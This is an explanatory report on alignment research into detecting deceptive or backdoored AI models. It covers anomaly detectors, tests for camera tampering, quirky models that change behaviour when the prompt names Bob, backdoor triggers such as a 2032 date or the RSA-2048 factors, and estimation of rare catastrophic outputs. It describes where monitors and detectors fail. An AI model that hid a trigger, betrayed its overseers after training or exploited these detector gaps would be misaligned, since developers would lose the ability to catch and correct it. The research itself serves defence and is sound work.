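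The opposite problem arises with a model that only pretends to cooperate. It might always choose the action that best helps it gain power, and so be helpful during training and betray us later for the same reason. Filan made a similar point to Mark Xu in 2023, arguing that if learning a new board game counts as the same kind of reasoning because the person is applying general principles, then waiting for an opportunity and eventually taking it might count as one kind of reasoning too.

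ARC has considered a test specifically for tampering, which removes some of an AI system's actions and checks whether the cameras contradict each other. If the system tampers with two cameras and we remove half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault. Removing half of an honest defence might let the robber take the diamond, but both cameras would still show the same thing. Matolcsi thinks the test could be useful in some cases but sees several problems. The number of subsets of actions grows exponentially, although a clever search might cope with that. If the system hires people to do the tampering, removing parts of its instructions may never produce a contradiction. And if the robber is the one tampering, an honest AI system that defends only half the cameras will also produce contradictory pictures, so the test would flag it.

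Matolcsi also discusses a simpler setting in which anomalies are clearly defined. A slow, trusted model T and a fast, untrusted model U solve the same tasks, and an anomaly is any input on which their answers differ. The detector has to run about as fast as U, so it cannot run T. In his hardest example, U is a strong chess program and T searches every possible continuation of the game, which takes exponential time. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi cannot imagine how to match U's activations to parts of T's search in order to detect when U deliberately plays badly.

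ARC has since put most of its work on mechanistic anomaly detection on hold while it studies why models perform well, which includes estimating their behaviour from the weights. Michael Winer reported for ARC in 2026 that the hope is still not a well-defined conjecture. He lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's research plan. He cannot explain how a detector would work, and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, and he believes success would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking.

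### Experiments with quirky language models

Researchers can build detectors without a definition and measure how often they succeed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did this with "quirky" language models, which answer as well as they can when the prompt contains the name Alice but follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contains the name Bob. The questions cover arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and other subjects. The detector learns what is normal from easy questions with Alice in the prompt, and then has to pick out the answers given with Bob in the prompt among hard questions. The faulty rule often gives the right answer, so, as with the diamond, the two methods can produce the same output.

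The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A simple detector averaged 0.95 in the original 2023 experiments. However, EleutherAI's *MAD research update* points out that a detector could have reached a perfect score by checking which of the two names was present. The researchers therefore introduced sixteen names of each kind and tested the detectors on names absent from their training data. This made detection harder on several datasets.

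A high AUROC does not guarantee good worst-case performance. Suppose a detector ranks 98% of anomalies above every normal input and the other 2% below every normal input. Its AUROC is 0.98, but it can catch the last 2% only by flagging every normal input as well. A dangerous model might fail in those cases. Also, if one input in a million is anomalous and the detector flags 1% of normal inputs, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for every real anomaly.

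*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* compares detectors based on several kinds of features:

- Activations. The detector measures how far a new input's internal activations lie from those on trusted prompts.
- Attribution. It estimates how much the answer would change if each attention head produced its average output instead of its actual one.
- Probe shift. It estimates how much such changes would damage a simple probe that predicts the model's answer from its activations.
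- Sparse autoencoder features. A separate network breaks the activations down into many features, and the detector counts those that never appeared on trusted prompts.

On Mistral 7B, the best detectors using the first three kinds of features all averaged about 0.85. On Llama 3.1 8B, the more capable model, the best average was 0.76. A method that also used the overall statistics of the unlabelled test inputs reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. But this method works only after a collection of anomalies has occurred, so it can't help against a disaster that happens only once.

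The table shows average and best scores among detectors trained only on trusted prompts. A defender could not know in advance which detector would be best for a given task.

| Task | Mistral: average, best | Llama: average, best | Did Llama learn Bob's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86, 1.00 | 0.93, 1.00 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 0.89, 1.00 | 0.92, 1.00 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91, 0.99 | 0.49, 0.58 | Yes |
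| Sentiment | 0.49, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.74 | Yes |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.52, 0.58 | No |
| Inference between sentences | 0.74, 0.96 | 0.53, 0.56 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.42, 0.57 | No |

The last three Llama results are not very informative, because a detector cannot find a difference in behaviour that the model never learned. The city populations result is more troubling, because Llama did learn Bob's behaviour there but the average detector did no better than guessing. In that dataset, the correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions addressed to Alice and for none of the hard ones. This flaw cannot fully explain the failure, because Mistral's detectors did well on the same task.

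EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that models may develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that the group's methods cannot reliably detect. The group lowered the work's priority after these results. Evidence from two models is not enough to show that detection gets harder as models become more capable.

None of these failures is a counterexample to Christiano's conjecture. The name in the prompt determines the behaviour, so a list of Bob-like names would be a fast and nearly perfect discriminator. As with the Fermat test, a good discriminator existed but the available method did not lead to it, in this case because the detectors could not identify the relevant difference from trusted examples alone.

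The successes are also hard to interpret. On Mistral, a typical detector scored 0.84 when Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.81 when they would not, so it was not just reacting to unusual outputs. But detection also worked very well for modular addition, a task on which Mistral had barely learned to treat the two kinds of names differently. The detectors may have been detecting the kind of name in that task rather than a different way of calculating.

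Detection usually succeeded when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart compared with the overall variation. When the squared distance was less than 1% of the total variance, no detector performed well. This may explain why elaborate features added little. Across datasets and layers, the scores of the sparse autoencoder detector and the basic activation detector had a correlation of 0.99. Attribution scores were less correlated, at 0.60, and did better on a few tasks, including sentiment on Llama, but simply combining them with activations did not improve the results. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the new attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use activations alone.

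The group also tried to detect images with small changes designed to fool a classifier. An activation detector scored about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such changes. The tests did not include attackers who adapt their inputs to the detector.

### Detection by shared parameters

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) does not use activations and reports much better results, though mostly on planted backdoors. The method makes many small random changes to the trained weights and records how the loss on each input varies. For a new input, which has no label, it measures the loss against the model's own original prediction. If the model relies on the same parameters for two inputs, their losses should tend to rise and fall together.

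Suppose an image classifier labels one picture "aeroplane" because of its wings and another because of a hidden checkerboard pattern. The first picture's loss should correlate with the losses on trusted pictures of aeroplanes. The second picture's loss should correlate with them much less, despite the shared label. For images, the detector averages a picture's correlations with the trusted pictures in each class and uses the highest average as its score, with a low score indicating an anomaly.

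Across seven backdoor attacks and four image datasets, the method achieved an average defence rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for several types of backdoor, including in models whose activations had been disguised. The method needs only a small trusted dataset and the ability to compute the model's gradients.

The paper also explains this theoretically. Changing the weights in "sensitive" directions quickly damages performance on trusted inputs, while changing them in "flat" directions hardly affects it. A hidden mechanism that used the sensitive directions would probably interfere with normal behaviour, and ordinary testing would reveal it. The mechanism should therefore depend mainly on flat directions, so its losses should vary differently from those on trusted inputs.

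This argument suits a backdoor that is separate from the model's normal behaviour. It is less convincing for Matolcsi's example of a model that cooperates and later betrays people through the same planning process, because both behaviours could depend on the same parameters. In its early results on other anomalies, the paper also counts flagging images unlike the training data as a success, but a vault guard that did this would sound the alarm at harmless novelties such as the robber's new drill. High scores on planted backdoors do not show how often such false alarms would occur.

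## Estimating failure probability from the weights

ARC has turned from anomaly detection to estimating how often a network fails, which is easier to measure. An estimator gives a probability p that a random input is bad, whereas a verifier has to prove that no bad input exists. If p is one in a trillion, a developer who runs the model a billion times should expect about 0.001 failures. This is a weaker guarantee than a proof because, if there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 10¹⁸ of them are still bad, and an attacker needs to find only one.

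*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls this task low probability estimation. Given a model, a formal distribution of inputs and a formal definition of a bad output, an algorithm must estimate the probability p of a bad output with too little computation to do so by sampling. If p is far below 1/N, N random inputs will almost always produce no bad outputs, whether p is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

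An event that is very rare in testing can become common in use. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well unless its input suggests that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might spot inconsistencies in them, such as an implausible president. An estimator would let testers randomise the details they are unsure about. They would not need to know which combination is convincing, as long as some combinations are and the estimator detects their small probability.

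### The presumption of independence

An estimator can beat sampling if it uses the network's structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates this with a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly 3 million samples, whereas sampling until a catastrophe occurs would take about 10¹⁸. The estimate would be rough, because a million samples contain about one hit on average, but even a hundred times as many samples would be far fewer than 10¹⁸.

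The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶ and the estimate is a trillion times too low.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose treating independence as a default. If we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y, and revise the estimate if we notice a connection. They call an argument heuristic if it is deductively valid except for such presumptions.

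The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near 10,000 is prime with probability about 1/9, so if x and x + 2 are independent, both are prime with probability about 1/81. This suggests about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The same argument wrongly predicts about as many pairs of the form x and x + 1. One of those two numbers is always even, and noticing this changes the estimate to zero.

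A heuristic estimator would take a quantity and any number of heuristic arguments about it, and always return a best guess, whereas a proof verifier gives no answer unless it accepts a proof or a disproof. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a heuristic estimator should have, but they knew of no estimator with all six. For example, its estimates should add up consistently, respect any proof it receives and stay the same if somebody repeats an argument.

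They do not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because some make it worse on their own. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and so doubles the estimated number of twin primes. But all the known corrections together raise that estimate by only about 30%, so applying just the first one moves it further from the likely true value.

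### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton tested a simple form of this idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a chosen token (a word or part of a word) getting the highest score as the model's next output. They drew inputs from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or hexadecimal digits, with the token at each position chosen independently.

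For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for sampling to be of any use. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely as under the original distribution, each hit on it counts as 1/1,000.
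- Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values or scores and reads off the probability of the rare output. The main version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final activations into two uncorrelated parts and presumes that these are independent. It can then combine each of the n first parts with each of the n second parts, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

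Importance sampling did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. A simpler extrapolation that assumes a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution was barely better than guessing a constant.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which may be infeasible. For example, the hash function SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can easily estimate that a random input does so with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Also, training a model to reduce an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, since both train on bad inputs found by search.

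The presumption of independence can fail here too, because uncorrelated quantities may still depend on each other. If x is a Gaussian with mean 0, x and x² are uncorrelated even though x determines x². Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that quadratic logit decomposition mainly overestimates the probability of rare events as a result. Their alternative works in stages, each of which keeps the activations that come closest to producing the chosen token and explores nearby activations. The final estimate is the product of the fractions that pass each stage, so nine stages that each pass a tenth would give 10⁻⁹.

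Which method wins depends on how we score errors. Squared error is a poor choice for tiny probabilities, since it hardly distinguishes 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate q is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is about 3.6 for an estimate 100 times too high and about 94 for one 100 times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs using the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have these probabilities in practice, and propose a loss that stays finite at zero. When over- and underestimates are penalized about equally, their method beats quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly ties with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition can do better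 because it tends to overestimate.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC adopted sampling as the benchmark for its theoretical work. Averaging a network's output over N random inputs estimates the mean output with an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that an algorithm can always match this accuracy by working from the network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

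Write M_θ for a network with weights θ, and ε for the error we tolerate. In its simplest form, the principle states that every architecture has an estimator G with the following property. For any weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most about as long as θ, such that for every ε:

- Time: G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of M_θ.
- Error: (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ].
- Method: G is mechanistic.

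The right-hand side of the error bound is the average error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. For example, if the output has variance 1 and ε is 0.01, G can take as long as 10,000 runs, and its estimate must be within 0.01 of the true average.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could state the average. ARC's main version therefore gives the network a second input c, the context, and the task is to estimate the average over x for a random c. The bound then applies to the squared error averaged over contexts. A short explanation cannot list the averages for a huge number of contexts, so it must contain more general information about the network.

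The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose an estimator starts from an uninformative explanation that puts a network's average output at 0, then runs 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 results don't change its estimate of 0 for the other inputs. Hilton says that ARC's researchers can tell with some confidence whether most algorithms are mechanistic, but cannot yet give a definition that others could check. Until they can, nobody can prove or refute the principle as a whole.

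The argument for the principle is that any deviation from a naive estimate is either due to chance or has a cause that an explanation can include. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a naive estimate gives 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the output depends on only ten of the bits, an explanation can list them, and the estimator can then compute the exact average by trying all 1,024 combinations.

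### Passing a distribution through the layers

The simplest mechanistic estimators never run the network on an input. They start with a description of the input distribution and work out what each layer does to it. Mean propagation does this for a ReLU network as follows:

1. Start with the mean and variance of the inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs, these are 0 and 1.
2. Use the weights to compute the mean and variance of each weighted sum in the next layer, presuming that the values feeding into it are uncorrelated.
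3. Treat each sum as Gaussian and compute the mean and variance after the ReLU. If the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, these are about 0.399σ and 0.341σ².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the output.

(The version that ARC analyses keeps only the average variance in each layer, which makes no difference in the example below.)

We can test this on the two neurons from the start of the report, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and a third neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂). Since h₁ − h₂ always equals x₁ − x₂, it has mean 0 and variance 2, so the third neuron's average output is 0.399 × √2 ≈ 0.564.

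Mean propagation correctly gives each first-layer neuron a mean of 0.564 and a variance of 0.682. The two neurons are negatively correlated because they are never both active, but the method treats them as uncorrelated and so gives h₁ − h₂ a variance of 2 × 0.682 ≈ 1.36.

Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of neurons varies together. At the ReLUs, it multiplies each pair's covariance by the two neurons' probabilities of being on. The sums x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ have covariance −2 and each neuron is on half the time, so the estimate is −2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = −0.5. The true value is about −0.318.

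| Method | Variance of h₁ − h₂ | Estimated average output |
|---|---|---|
| Mean propagation | 1.36 | 0.466 |
| Covariance propagation | 2.36 | 0.613 |
| Exact calculation | 2 | 0.564 |

Covariance propagation halves the error here but overshoots, because multiplying by the two probabilities keeps only the first term of an infinite series. The series is in powers of the correlation between the two sums, which is −1 in this example, so the later terms matter. In a random network of width 256, the correlation between two neurons is typically around 1/16, so the second term is only about 2% of the first.

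Cumulant propagation extends the method to cumulants, a sequence of statistics that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a single neuron's distribution is and how three neurons vary together. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

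A ReLU's output is far from Gaussian, since it is often exactly zero and never negative. But each neuron in the next layer adds up many of these outputs with random weights, and sums of many small contributions tend towards a Gaussian. The higher cumulants of these sums therefore shrink as the network gets wider, so an algorithm can ignore those above some order K.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu (not the Gabriel Wu who ran the language model experiments with Hilton), Lecomte and colleagues (2026) found that this works only with corrections. A neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, so cutting the series short gives a bad estimate of its variance, however wide the network is. Their algorithm computes such terms separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell with width.

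### Results for wide random networks

The 2026 paper studies fully connected networks with independent Gaussian weights and Gaussian inputs. The algorithm takes the weights of one such network and estimates its average output over random inputs. For a network of width n and fixed depth, the mean squared error is proportional to 1/nᴷ.

Tracking more cumulants takes a lot of computation, because every combination of K neurons has its own order-K cumulant. At width 256, that means about 17 million cumulants for K = 3 and 4.3 billion for K = 4. Wu and colleagues found a factorised representation that speeds up the calculation by about a factor of n. They proved that it reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, as long as ε² is at most of order 1/n². The proof covers only polynomial activations, which excludes ReLU, though they expect it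 to extend to most other activations.

They also tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to order 4. For the true averages, they ran about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256, the results depended strongly on depth:

| Hidden layers | Factorised algorithm compared with sampling, for the same number of arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
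| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, whereas depth does not affect the error of sampling. The algorithm did poorly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants could make it worse. It also did less well when they measured running time instead of arithmetic operations, which they attribute mostly to unoptimised code, but it still beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers.

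The advantage was larger for rare events. In one test, the last layer output 1 if its weighted sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output was a small probability p. Sampling N inputs gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N, while always answering zero gives a squared error of p², so zero is the better answer once p falls below about 1/N. With computation equivalent to 5,695 samples, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around 2 × 10⁻⁶, about a hundredth of 1/N. It beat all the alternatives down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, below which no method did much better than always answering zero.

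A developer could also train a network to lower its estimated failure probability, because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights. Ordinary training may never sample a dangerous event that occurs once in a billion inputs, in which case the network cannot learn to avoid it. As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by reducing the estimated difference between their outputs. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

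### Random formulas and permanents

The Alignment Research Center has applied the same approach to problems that are hard to solve exactly. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers the problem of estimating the share of assignments that satisfy every clause of a random 3-SAT formula. Each clause is a function that equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, so the formula is the product of its clauses. The algorithm multiplies in one clause at a time. After each step, it keeps only the parts of the result that are likely to matter for the final average, given what the remaining random clauses tend to look like. Without this simplification, the product's description could grow exponentially.

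This roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. The same is true for the probability that every neuron in a random one-layer ReLU network is on.

ARC has had less success estimating the permanent of a random table of zeros and ones, where its estimator still performs much worse than sampling. In the earlier example of workers and jobs, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a suitable job. Computing it exactly is #P-complete, although the determinant, which adds up the same terms with minus signs on half of them, is easy to compute.

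We can accurately estimate the share of assignments that satisfy a formula without learning whether any assignment does. Take a random formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, each on three different variables. A random assignment makes each clause true with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, all of them would be true with probability (7/8)⁴³⁰, or about 10⁻²⁵. Multiplying this by the 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments predicts about 150,000 satisfying ones, yet roughly half of all such formulas have none. The estimate of 10⁻²⁵ has a tiny squared error whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

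### One bad input in 2¹⁰⁰

The matching sampling principle has the same limitation, which is why it does not contradict the hardness of verification. Suppose a network has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on exactly one of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs and 0 on all others. Write μ for 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Then:

- the average output is μ
- the variance is μ − μ²
- the estimate 0 has a squared error of μ²
- the principle allows a squared error of ε²(μ − μ²)

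The estimate 0 is therefore good enough if μ² ≤ ε²(μ − μ²). Dividing by μ and rearranging gives

1/ε² ≤ (1 − μ)/μ = 2¹⁰⁰ − 1.

An estimator can output 0 and still match sampling unless it has time for 2¹⁰⁰ runs of the network, which would take about 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ runs per second. The same is true when averaging over contexts if each context has at most one bad input.

If the network has no bad input, an estimate of 0 is exactly right. An estimator can therefore answer 0 for both the safe network and the unsafe one and meet the error bound each time. This applies to the branch in the vault network if its formula has 100 variables and at most one satisfying assignment, so an estimator can do as well as sampling there without solving the formula.

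The problem would again be NP-hard if the estimate had to be within a factor of two of the true probability for every network. The argument is the same as for estimating a network's maximum output within any factor. The Itakura–Saito loss comes closer to this stricter standard because it gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero when the true probability is positive.

Another reason the hardness results don't apply to the theorem about random networks is that the theorem bounds an average over random weights, whereas the reductions use weights chosen to encode a formula.

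An accurate estimate would not be enough to detect a trigger either. In the cryptographic construction described earlier, the original and backdoored functions differ on a single input. With 100 input bits, their average outputs differ by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so an estimator may return the same number for both. Even the exact average describes the network as a whole, so judging a particular input would still require the explanation behind the estimate and a way to check whether it covers that input.

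ARC's example of a 10⁻¹⁸ catastrophe goes beyond what the principle guarantees, because with 3 million samples an answer of zero would also have met the error bound. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, which it expects trained networks to be. The principle's relevance to rare catastrophes depends on this being true, which nobody has proved.

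### Random weights and trained weights

A heuristic estimate does not itself include a bound on its error, and a single unnoticed correlation can make it wrong by a factor of a trillion. An interval bound on a network's output, by contrast, is valid whatever the network's neurons do. The theorem of Wu and colleagues does bound the error of heuristic estimates, but only on average, so it does not bound the error for the particular network a developer has trained.

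ARC accepts this to get methods that might work where proofs are infeasible. A proof has to rule out every possible correlation, but a heuristic estimate only has to account for the ones somebody has found. For trained networks, ARC aims for an accuracy guarantee that holds on average over the randomness in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

Current methods do not provide such a guarantee. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. Training can make specific high-order cumulants important, which an algorithm that tracks only low-order ones would miss. The three-neuron example above is a simple case of weights that create a strong correlation. ARC hopes to supply the missing information as advice, updated after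 each training step, and expects this to be much harder than the base case.

Hilton makes a similar point about backdoors. There may be no efficient way to find a backdoor from the weights, so the principle allows the explanation to identify it. The estimator then only has to determine how often the backdoor is active.

### Which inputs to average over

Estimates also depend on the input distribution, and real inputs are neither Gaussian nor sequences of independent tokens. Matolcsi discusses this problem in *Low Probability Estimation*. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are assumed to be independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones.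 If the three properties always came together, the probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 25 million times higher. The weights may not reflect this correlation, because it comes from the people who write the prompts.

According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model "knows". If the weights represent the correlation, the explanation should capture it, and if they do not, the model cannot exploit it. Matolcsi considers this standard reasonable for deliberate misbehaviour, but it means giving up on predicting accidental failures, because a model usually has no information about how often real users will trigger them. He reports that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what "knows" means here. If it means the probability that a scheming model assigns to its own signal for a coup, then extracting that probability is the original problem of eliciting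 latent knowledge.

ARC suggests handling structured inputs by treating a generative model and the classifier under test as a single network with random inputs. The generative model might turn random noise into pictures of animals, for example. The estimate then applies to the generated pictures, which may differ from those that users submit.

Developers could also use the estimate just as a quantity to minimize during training. An attacker, possibly an AI system, would look for distributions on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, and training would then lower that estimate. Matolcsi considers this promising, even with much simpler estimators than ARC has in mind. But he doubts that an attacker could describe realistic distributions on which a model might misbehave without being able to name a single bad input. If the estimator has flaws, training may also lower the estimate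 without making the model safer.

Some triggers have negligible probability under any ordinary input distribution. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but a random guess has less than a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being right. By the calculation above, an estimator could return zero for this model at any feasible budget, and even the correct estimate would be too small to influence training.

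Hilton responds by defining the distribution indirectly, for instance as "all inputs whose hash starts with a long string of zeros", even if nobody can produce such an input. Catastrophe could be likely on such a distribution, and an estimator that works from structure might be able to handle it. Matolcsi notes that ARC acknowledges the problem, but he knows of no worked-out solution.

Matolcsi's biggest worry is that low probability estimation may not work at all for realistic behaviour. Suppose we want to estimate how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random English words, to write at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". A story can reach that ending in countless ways, and Matolcsi sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web as it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds. When an audience member asked about long interactions of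 this kind, Hilton agreed that the method would have to cover repeated sampling and calls to outside programs, and said that this sounds "scarily ambitious".

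## Whether short explanations exist and can be found during training

The matching sampling principle assumes that every network comes with a short explanation. But a network's behaviour might have no explanation short enough to be useful, or it might have one that takes too much computation to find. It helps to treat these two problems separately, because evidence about whether explanations exist is of little use in finding them.

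### Outrageous coincidences

ARC's confidence that explanations exist comes from mathematics. Timothy Gowers asked why his fellow mathematicians firmly believe some unproved statements, such as that all ten digits are equally common in π. He proposed a no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be some argument, perhaps falling short of a proof, that makes this unsurprising. Nobody has seen any sign of such an argument, so mathematicians assume that the digits are evenly spread.

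Eric Neyman turned this into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

When n = 20, 2⁴⁰ inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit shuffled inputs at random, each of these would have a one in 2²⁰ chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million to do so. The chance that none would is about e^(−2²⁰), or 10^(−455,000). Neyman's random circuits have n² layers of n gates, which allows fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits at this size. We should therefore not expect even one of them to have property P by chance alone.

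Yet such circuits exist. One simply negates every bit, so an input ending in 20 zeros gives an output ending in 20 ones. It has the property for an obvious reason, and the conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a reason that fits into a short string. Formally, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that reads a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept
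- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept

### Why the conjecture asks for less than a proof

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard. Given any ordinary circuit D with n input bits, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It changes nothing if D(x) = 1, and negates every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P if and only if D is unsatisfiable. (Neyman's footnote has "satisfiable" here, which is a slip.)

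If V had to accept every circuit with property P and reject every circuit without it, its advice strings would be short proofs of unsatisfiability, and NP would equal coNP. ARC's researchers expect NP and coNP to differ, in which case any V that accepts every circuit with P must also accept some without it. The conjecture could still hold, because it allows V to wrongly accept up to about 1% of random circuits, and all of V's errors could lie within that 1%.

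Neyman gives an example of a harmless mistake by V. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n bits with no discernible pattern. Only the 2ⁿ settings of the middle n bits matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros. Such a circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%, and there may be no short reason why a particular one does. V can still accept every circuit of this kind if the advice identifies the unchanged bits, because hardly any random circuit leaves n bits unchanged. A proof checker could not accept them all, because it would be wrong about the 63% that lack P.

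### Evidence for and against

The conjecture is open, and Neyman suspects that, if true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A proof would have to rule out the possibility that some circuit has property P by chance. He thinks researchers could still find a specific verifier that very probably works.

ARC did prove a simpler version, described in the online discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns random graphs with three groups of n points, where each possible edge between groups appears with probability about 1/√n. With n = 10,000, such a graph has about 3 million edges and a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. If the number of triangles grows faster than n^1.75, which is about 10 million here, a short advice string can convince a verifier that the graph is special. The verifier runs in linear time, so it cannot count the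 triangles directly. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents. ARC took this as a sign that these settings were too simple to be informative, and moved on to circuits.

Two earlier versions of the conjecture for circuits failed. The first was about circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could handle those without advice by running a few random inputs. The second was about circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling doesn't work for that property, but many natural kinds of random circuit almost always compute a constant, so the property would not be surprising. Reversible circuits avoid both problems, as far as anyone knows. Hilton says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if property P turned out to be common among random circuits.

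Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to one of its proponents in the same discussion. No refutation has appeared. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, with one plausible extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms. If so, refuting a strong form would also cast doubt on the weak one.

The Hadamard conjecture is an awkward case for the broader principle. It states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. If we treat the pairs of rows as independent, we should expect no such tables beyond a size of about 10, but mathematicians overwhelmingly believe that they exist. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) reports that ARC looked for a simple reason why they exist and found none.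 ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

Obfuscation alone does not refute the existence claim. Suppose someone takes a program with property P and a clear explanation, and obfuscates it using a random string r. The advice can then consist of the original program, r and the explanation. A verifier repeats the obfuscation, confirms that it gives the same circuit and checks the explanation of the original. A short explanation of the obfuscated circuit therefore exists, although someone who saw only that circuit would probably have no feasible way to find it.

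### A version for neural networks

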